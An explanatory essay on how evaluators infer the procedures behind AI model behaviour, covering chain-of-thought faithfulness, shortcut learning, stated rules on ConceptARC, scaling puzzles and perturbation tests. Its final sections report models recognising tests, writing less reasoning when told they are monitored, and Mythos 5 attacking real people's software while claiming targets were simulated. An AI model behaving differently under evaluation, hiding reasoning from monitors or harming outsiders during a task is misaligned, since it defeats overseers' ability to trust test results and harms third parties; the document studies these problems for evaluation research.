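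Removing steps does not fully answer this objection, because the remaining text may still contain their results. Deleting "carry 1" from the working for 47 + 38 could leave the answer unchanged if the next line is "4 + 3 + 1 = 8", but the model might have needed the deleted words to write that line. The experiment does show that a reader cannot assume every step contributes to the answer. The model appeared to be checking its own work in some of the decorative steps.

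### Summaries and replies from the companies

Zhao and colleagues tested only models whose weights are public. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models. Outsiders see at most summaries, which may leave out mistakes, repetition and abandoned attempts. An evaluator who finds a carry in a summary therefore cannot be sure the raw chain of thought contained one. Outsiders also cannot edit text they never receive, so evidence from edited traces comes mainly from open models and the companies' own staff. It may not apply to the models most people use.

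In May 2026 an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the company had released the chain of thought and that the model reasons as a human would. But the released document was a summary that two experts had rewritten with help from another OpenAI model. Readers cannot tell from it which of the original steps the answer depended on, though it may explain the proof well.

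Bubeck also dismissed some of the critics' research. He said a 2025 paper in which Apple researchers reported that accuracy collapsed on hard puzzles was wrong, and that models since GPT-5.5 do not have the training quirk behind the result. This is a reasonable reply to a claim about what models can do, and the critics agree that findings on small models may not apply to the best ones. But a more accurate model could still write steps that do not describe its computation.

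Not all company researchers share Bubeck's confidence. Pavel Izmailov, who works at New York University and Anthropic and helped to build Anthropic's first reasoning model, doubts that reinforcement learning encourages faithful chains of thought. Kambhampati goes further and suggests that the text works like mumbling to jog one's memory, making a useful continuation more likely without recording any reasoning. This would fit the shuffled-maze results, but it doesn't readily explain why models in METR's tests wrote out the necessary steps so consistently.

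### Length as a measure of time

Even when a company hides a model's reasoning, it may report how many tokens the model wrote. Researchers have used this number as a substitute for response time. In 2025, Andrea de Varda and colleagues gave people and reasoning models the same seven types of problem, including arithmetic, logic puzzles and coloured-grid puzzles, and compared people's response times with the models' token counts (MIT News, *The cost of thinking*). Arithmetic took people the least time and models the fewest tokens, while the coloured grids took the most of both.

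*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (Hu and Wang, 2026) correlates the length of the reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with response time. The correlation was 0.97 across the averages for the seven types of problem (1 would be a perfect match). Among problems of the same type, it averaged 0.57, so length accounted for roughly a third of the variation in response time.

These correlations are much weaker evidence about subtasks than Sternberg's response times, because Sternberg had worked out what response times different kinds of search would produce. Any two systems that do more work on harder problems could produce a positive correlation, even if they work differently. In replies to critics, De Varda and colleagues defended the match as a similarity at the rational level, not in the algorithms. De Varda also told MIT News that the models' actual computations probably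 do not happen in language, since their written reasoning often contains errors or nonsense even when the answer is right.

Vankov, Adolfi and colleagues (2026), in *Correlations without causation do not support claims of human–LLM reasoning alignment*, asked whether models needed their written reasoning. They varied the length of the reasoning that gpt-oss-120b wrote, and in one condition removed it. Accuracy hardly changed on five of six types of problem. This is evidence that many of those answers did not depend on the written reasoning, so its length is a doubtful measure of the work behind them. Vankov and colleagues suggest that the models learned to write more about harder problems because their training examples contained longer reasoning for those problems.

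The maze results give this explanation some support. When Valmeekam and colleagues tested a model on the type of maze it had trained on, the length of its traces rose with the length of the A\* search (a correlation of 0.40). On an unfamiliar type, the correlation was 0.02. However, Hu and Wang cite a study that points the other way. Models trained to imitate other models' chains of thought matched human response times less well than the models they imitated, with an average correlation of 0.34 instead of 0.64. Such a large drop would be surprising if imitation were the whole explanation.

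Hu and Wang also looked for a more specific pattern. People took longer to add numbers when there was a carry, but the difference was reliable only when the problem used numerals, not words. Similarly, gpt-oss-120b wrote significantly more for sums with a carry when they used numerals. A smaller version of the model did not match people as well. The carry effect comes closer to a behavioural signature because it concerns one step, not difficulty in general. But sums with a carry also tend to have larger digits, and a model might write more about those for other reasons. Testers could separate the effects of carrying and digit size by comparing 45 + 35 with 45 + 34, which have almost the same digits, but only the first has a carry.

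Results from other tasks are mixed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports a match between human and model effort on problems that require finding an explanation. For at least one model, the match remained strong after the researchers allowed for the extra time people take to read longer problems. Davidson (2025), in *AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks*, found that the reasoning effort of three models predicted how long people took to judge online content. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026), which used invented words, found no general match between the number of tokens models wrote and human response times, although OpenAI's o4-mini tended to write more about the items that took people longer.

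## What knowing the subtasks adds to predicting untested behaviour

If two algorithms give the same answer to every input, as column addition and partial sums do, an evaluator who cares only about a model's answers loses nothing by mistaking one for the other. The mistake matters when the algorithms agree only on the inputs that testers have tried. If a test contains only sums without a carry, a model that adds by columns would score 100 per cent, and so would a model that adds by columns but never carries. An evaluator who knew which procedure each model used could predict, without testing either, that the first will answer 85 to 47 + 38 and the second 75.

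Testers can rarely try every input. They could add a particular sum, such as 47 + 38, to the test, but they often don't know which untested inputs would lead the possible algorithms to give different answers. In safety evaluation, the inputs that matter most may arise only when people use the model for real work.

### Word overlap in place of reading

In 2019 Tom McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen studied a task in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. For example, "The judge and the lawyer arrived" implies "The lawyer arrived". In the standard examples of the time, a sentence that contained all the words of another usually implied it. A model could therefore do well by checking whether the words overlap and ignoring how they fit together.

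The researchers wrote new pairs of sentences on which this shortcut often fails. For example, "The judge thanked the lawyer" contains every word of "The lawyer thanked the judge" but does not imply it. BERT, then a leading language model from Google, answered about 84 per cent of a standard test correctly. On the new pairs, it was nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but scored far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing when the shortcut gave the wrong one.

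Neither guessing nor careful reading would produce scores that low, which suggests that BERT relied on something closely related to word overlap. The scores don't show that it compared the sentences word by word, because a model that worked out a rough meaning for each sentence but lost track of the word order would make the same mistakes. Either process would cause more errors on sentences that swap who did what to whom, so an evaluator can predict those errors without knowing which process BERT used.

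### Checking the rules that models state

Another way to look for shortcuts is to ask a model for the rule as well as the answer. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, using 480 visual puzzles from the ConceptARC collection. In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, such as removing the top and bottom objects, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. The models received the grids as tables of numbers, with an arbitrary number from 0 to 9 for each colour.

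The researchers classified each stated rule as the one the puzzle's designers intended, an unintended one that still fitted the examples, or wrong. The table shows how often each solver produced the correct grid, and how many of those correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule.

| Solver | Correct grids | Correct grids with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
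| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73% | about 7% |

The comparison with people is approximate, because people saw pictures instead of numbers and the researchers could not classify about 19 per cent of the rules that people gave alongside correct grids.

A model's stated rule can predict its behaviour on new inputs. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to pick the middle colour in a strip. Claude's stated rule was to find the numbers that appear least often and, if there were several, pick the second smallest of them. For a strip with colours numbered 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5. For 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2, but Claude's still gives 5. An evaluator who saw only correct answers would have no reason to try the second strip.

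But a model may not have used the rule it states, as with Claude 3.5 Haiku's account of its addition. Beger and colleagues found that the grid matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined. The two outputs are therefore usually consistent, but the model may not have used the rule to produce the grid. Claude's answer to 5, 2, 8 would be better evidence. The stated rules also varied between runs, so a rule from one run is an uncertain guide to the next. When each model attempted the same 48 puzzles three times, its rule fell into the same group every time in only about 55 per cent of eligible cases.

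Accuracy could also understate the models' abilities. When given the puzzles as images and allowed to run code, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for only 29.2 per cent. For Gemini, the figures were 23.5 and 5.8 per cent. The models had apparently found many rules that they then failed to apply, and a score for the final grid cannot distinguish this from failing to find the rule.

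More test grids per puzzle would help. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) created 1,600 new puzzles with ten test grids each. The best of the openly available models they tested solved 63 per cent of the grids on average, but every model solved all ten grids for fewer than 24 per cent of the puzzles. If a model always either applied the right rule perfectly or failed on every grid, these two figures would be equal. The models must therefore often have solved only some of a puzzle's grids, either because their rule worked only in some cases or because they made mistakes in applying a correct rule. Testers could try to tell these causes apart by checking whether the failures have something in common.

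Mondorf and colleagues also examined the models' activations. Puzzles that required the same operation, such as recolouring or moving objects, had similar internal representations even when the designers had assigned them to different concepts. The benchmark's concepts, such as "inside and outside", were therefore poor predictors of which puzzles the models represented similarly.

### What failure on larger puzzles shows

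A general algorithm should keep working as problems grow, so testers sometimes use larger problems to find out whether a model has one. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Apple, 2025) did this by varying the size of four kinds of puzzle and comparing models that reason in writing with similar models that do not. The models without written reasoning did as well or better on small puzzles. Written reasoning helped on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds of model scored zero on the largest.

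One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without ever placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The same short procedure works for any number of discs, so a model that solves the puzzle with five discs but always fails with fifteen might seem not to have been using that procedure.

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the tests treated a failure to write out every move as a failure to reason. The shortest solution for *n* discs takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five discs and 32,767 for fifteen. At ten tokens per move, the longer solution would need about 330,000 tokens, more than many models could write at the time. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* also pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution, and that the length of a solution is a poor measure of difficulty.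 It recommended accepting solutions in other forms, which could include a program that prints the moves.

These are good objections to treating the zeros as evidence of a limit on reasoning. A correct program would show that a model can state the procedure, but not that it followed that procedure when listing the moves for a small tower.

Even without output limits or impossible puzzles, a model's accuracy can collapse on larger puzzles while it uses the right procedure throughout. Suppose a model follows the procedure but makes a mistake on one move in a thousand, and any mistake ruins the solution. It would solve 88 per cent of puzzles with seven discs (0.999^127), 36 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with twelve. A model that had memorised solutions to small puzzles would also succeed on those and fail on large ones.

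Testers can tell these explanations apart by where the failures occur. If the model makes occasional slips, its first mistake should be about equally likely at every move it reaches, and accuracy should fall gradually as the number of moves grows. If it has memorised whole solutions, accuracy should drop suddenly at the first unfamiliar size. Testers could also start a small tower from an unusual legal position, which the model should handle if it works out each move but not if it recites a standard solution. This second test is better evidence about small towers, because it doesn't assume that the model uses the same steps at every size.

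The disagreement has continued as models have improved. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI thinks models since GPT-5.5 no longer have the problem, but he did not cite a repeat of the experiment and told Quanta Magazine that it would be interesting to revisit the results. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University thinks the puzzles showed a limit on how many steps the models had learned to imitate. On this view, newer models can imitate more steps but mostly still do not learn the algorithm. Success on larger puzzles would fit both views. It would refute the claim that reasoning models must fail at a particular size, but testers would need something like the unusual starting positions to find out how the models succeed.

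Linzen, whose laboratory published results similar to Apple's, wants AI systems to apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning. Someone who needs only reliability can measure it directly at the problem sizes they care about. The steps the model performs matter when people plan to rely on it at sizes they have not tested.

### Which inputs a system uses

Testers also change one part of an input and check whether the answer changes. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (September 2026) worked out when such changes reveal which inputs a system uses. In their example, a system estimates the speed of a falling droplet from a video that shows the droplet next to a ruler. If the frame rate is fixed, the system needs the distance *m* that the droplet moves in pixels and the number of millimetres per pixel *c*, which it can read from the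 ruler.

The theorem assumes that the system's answer has the form

*κ* × *m*^*p* × *c*^*q*,

where *κ* is a constant. The exponents *p* and *q* record how the answer depends on each input, and an exponent of 0 means that the system ignores that input. A system that measures speed correctly has *p* = *q* = 1.

Testers can change the numbers on the ruler so that *c* doubles, which multiplies the answer by 2^*q*. They can also double the size of the whole picture, ruler included. This doubles *m* and halves *c*, which multiplies the answer by 2^(*p* − *q*).

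| System | *p* | *q* | Effect of relabelling the ruler | Effect of enlarging the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs correctly | 1 | 1 | Answer doubles | No change |
| Ignores the ruler | 1 | 0 | No change | Answer doubles |
| Always gives the same answer | 0 | 0 | No change | No change |

Relabelling gives *q* and enlarging gives *p* − *q*, so the two tests together determine both exponents. Relabelling alone cannot distinguish a system that ignores the ruler from one that ignores the whole video, and enlarging alone cannot distinguish a correct measurement from a constant answer. A more extreme label would not replace the enlarging test, because making *c* ten times larger multiplies the answer by 10^*q*, which does not depend on *p*. In general, a system with *n* inputs requires at least *n* such tests, and the logarithms of the changes must be linearly independent, so that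 no test merely combines the others.

A test can show that a system uses an input without showing which subtasks the system performs with it. Suppose the droplet moves 200 pixels in 0.01 seconds, and each pixel represents 0.05 millimetres. One system converts the distance to 10 millimetres and divides by the time to get 1,000 millimetres per second. Another divides first to get 20,000 pixels per second, then converts that to 1,000 millimetres per second, so it never computes the distance in millimetres. Both systems have the same exponents for every input, so no set of these tests can distinguish them.

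The tests can still rule out some subtasks. If *q* is 0, the ruler does not affect the answer, so the system cannot be using a conversion that depends on the ruler.

The theorem has a narrow scope because many functions, including addition, do not have the required form. Doubling the first number multiplies the answer to 47 + 38 by 1.55 but the answer to 10 + 75 by only 1.12, so the effect depends on the question as well as on the system.

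The researchers' own experiment had the same limit. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that can process video, with rulers relabelled to halve or double *c*. The model's speed estimates should have halved or doubled too, but in both cases they fell on average to about 80 per cent of their previous value. This gives *q* = 0.33 for halving and *q* = −0.31 for doubling, so no single exponent describes the model. Its estimate was 1.5 metres per second for 214 of 243 items, which suggests that its answers mostly did not depend on the video.

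Khanbayov and colleagues also calculated that a system could score one third without looking at the ruler. Their test used three labels equally often, so the system could always report the scale of one of them. Three models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, read the scale correctly at most once in about 240 attempts. When the researchers told them to report one particular scale whatever the video showed, all three scored exactly one third.

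### When behaviour depends on signs of being tested

Safety evaluators want to know how a model will behave after release. If the model can tell a test from real use, its behaviour may depend on whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* that behavioural tests then cannot establish that the model is aligned, meaning that it reliably follows the intended rules or goals.

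The February 2026 argument has three assumptions: evaluators observe a finite set of interactions, a model's behaviour may depend on signs of being tested, and at least two hypotheses about the model predict the same behaviour in the observed interactions but different behaviour in others. If these hold, the evaluators' results are equally probable under each of these hypotheses, so they cannot favour one over another.

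The conclusion depends mainly on the third assumption, and it follows from that assumption even if the model knows nothing about tests, because a finite test covers only part of the input-output mapping. Signs of being tested make it harder to infer the rest. A large random sample of real conversations can show that bad behaviour is rare in such conversations. But if the model recognises tests, a million more tests may show only how it behaves in tests.

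Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with three imaginary robots that have to cross a bridge over lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but only half the time in real use. The first robot detects and avoids lava, and the second just follows the guardrails. The third takes the safe path when it sees many guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut to save steps. All three pass every test. The second robot resembles BERT because it relies on a cue that usually goes with the right answer, while the third uses the guardrails as a sign that it should behave well. If evaluators knew which robot avoids lava by detecting it, they could predict which one would be safe without guardrails.

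The same paper also proves a result that is more encouraging for testers. Let *V* be the largest difference between the probability of any behaviour in tests and its probability in real use, and let *I* be the amount of information the model's observations give about which of the two it is in. If tests and real use are equally likely beforehand, then

*V* ≤ √(2*I*).

Suppose the available signs would let a model correctly guess 55 per cent of the time whether it is being tested. Then *I* is about 0.005 in natural units, so no behaviour can be more than about 10 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If the model can always tell, *I* is 0.69 and the limit exceeds 100 percentage points, so it rules nothing out. Realistic tests therefore improve behavioural evidence if evaluators can make them hard to recognise.

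Current models often notice when they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in December, reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 per cent of cases. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 describes this finding in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

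That figure does not show that the model concluded it was in a test, or that the thought changed what it did. The thought would also be a poor sign of a test if the model had it equally often in real use. OpenAI found that its AI agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a program was monitoring them, which is evidence that such signs can affect output.

Good behaviour in a test can therefore have two explanations that predict different behaviour in real use. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but disagree about whether the cause was better training or awareness of being evaluated.

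Bad behaviour is easier to interpret, even if the model appears to think the situation is unreal. During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack the software of real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. It could evidently recognise the harm, but this did not reliably stop it during the larger task. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model writes about simulations.

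*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026), a theory of what evaluators can observe, explains part of this asymmetry. A system that can distinguish two inputs can always treat them alike, but a system that can't distinguish them has to. A model that behaves differently in tests and in otherwise identical real tasks must therefore be able to tell them apart, but a model that behaves the same in both may also be able to.

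### What internal evidence could add

In the lava example, testers need no internal evidence because they know the guardrails are the cue that matters and can remove them to see what each robot does. With a language model, testers may not know which details reveal that it is being tested, and removing one may leave many others. If researchers could find an internal state that represents "this is a test", they could suppress it while leaving the test unchanged. If the model then behaved worse, that would suggest it had behaved well partly because it recognised the test.

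Anthropic already uses internal evidence to look for this kind of awareness. In a forum post, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the company's report on Mythos 5.2. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge rated how strongly the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to what it did. In 43 per cent of transcripts, the rating was high enough to indicate a link to a concrete choice, up from 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The objection is fair, because such a link could mean that the model behaved better, worse or merely differently.

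Suppressing the state would address that question more directly, but a null result would be hard to interpret because the model might store the same information elsewhere. Mahran argues that if a probe gives the same result for two internal states, it cannot prove that the model fails to distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro adds that nobody has yet found a reliable way to show that an internal feature reflects robust alignment rather than a superficial rule that happens to work in tests.
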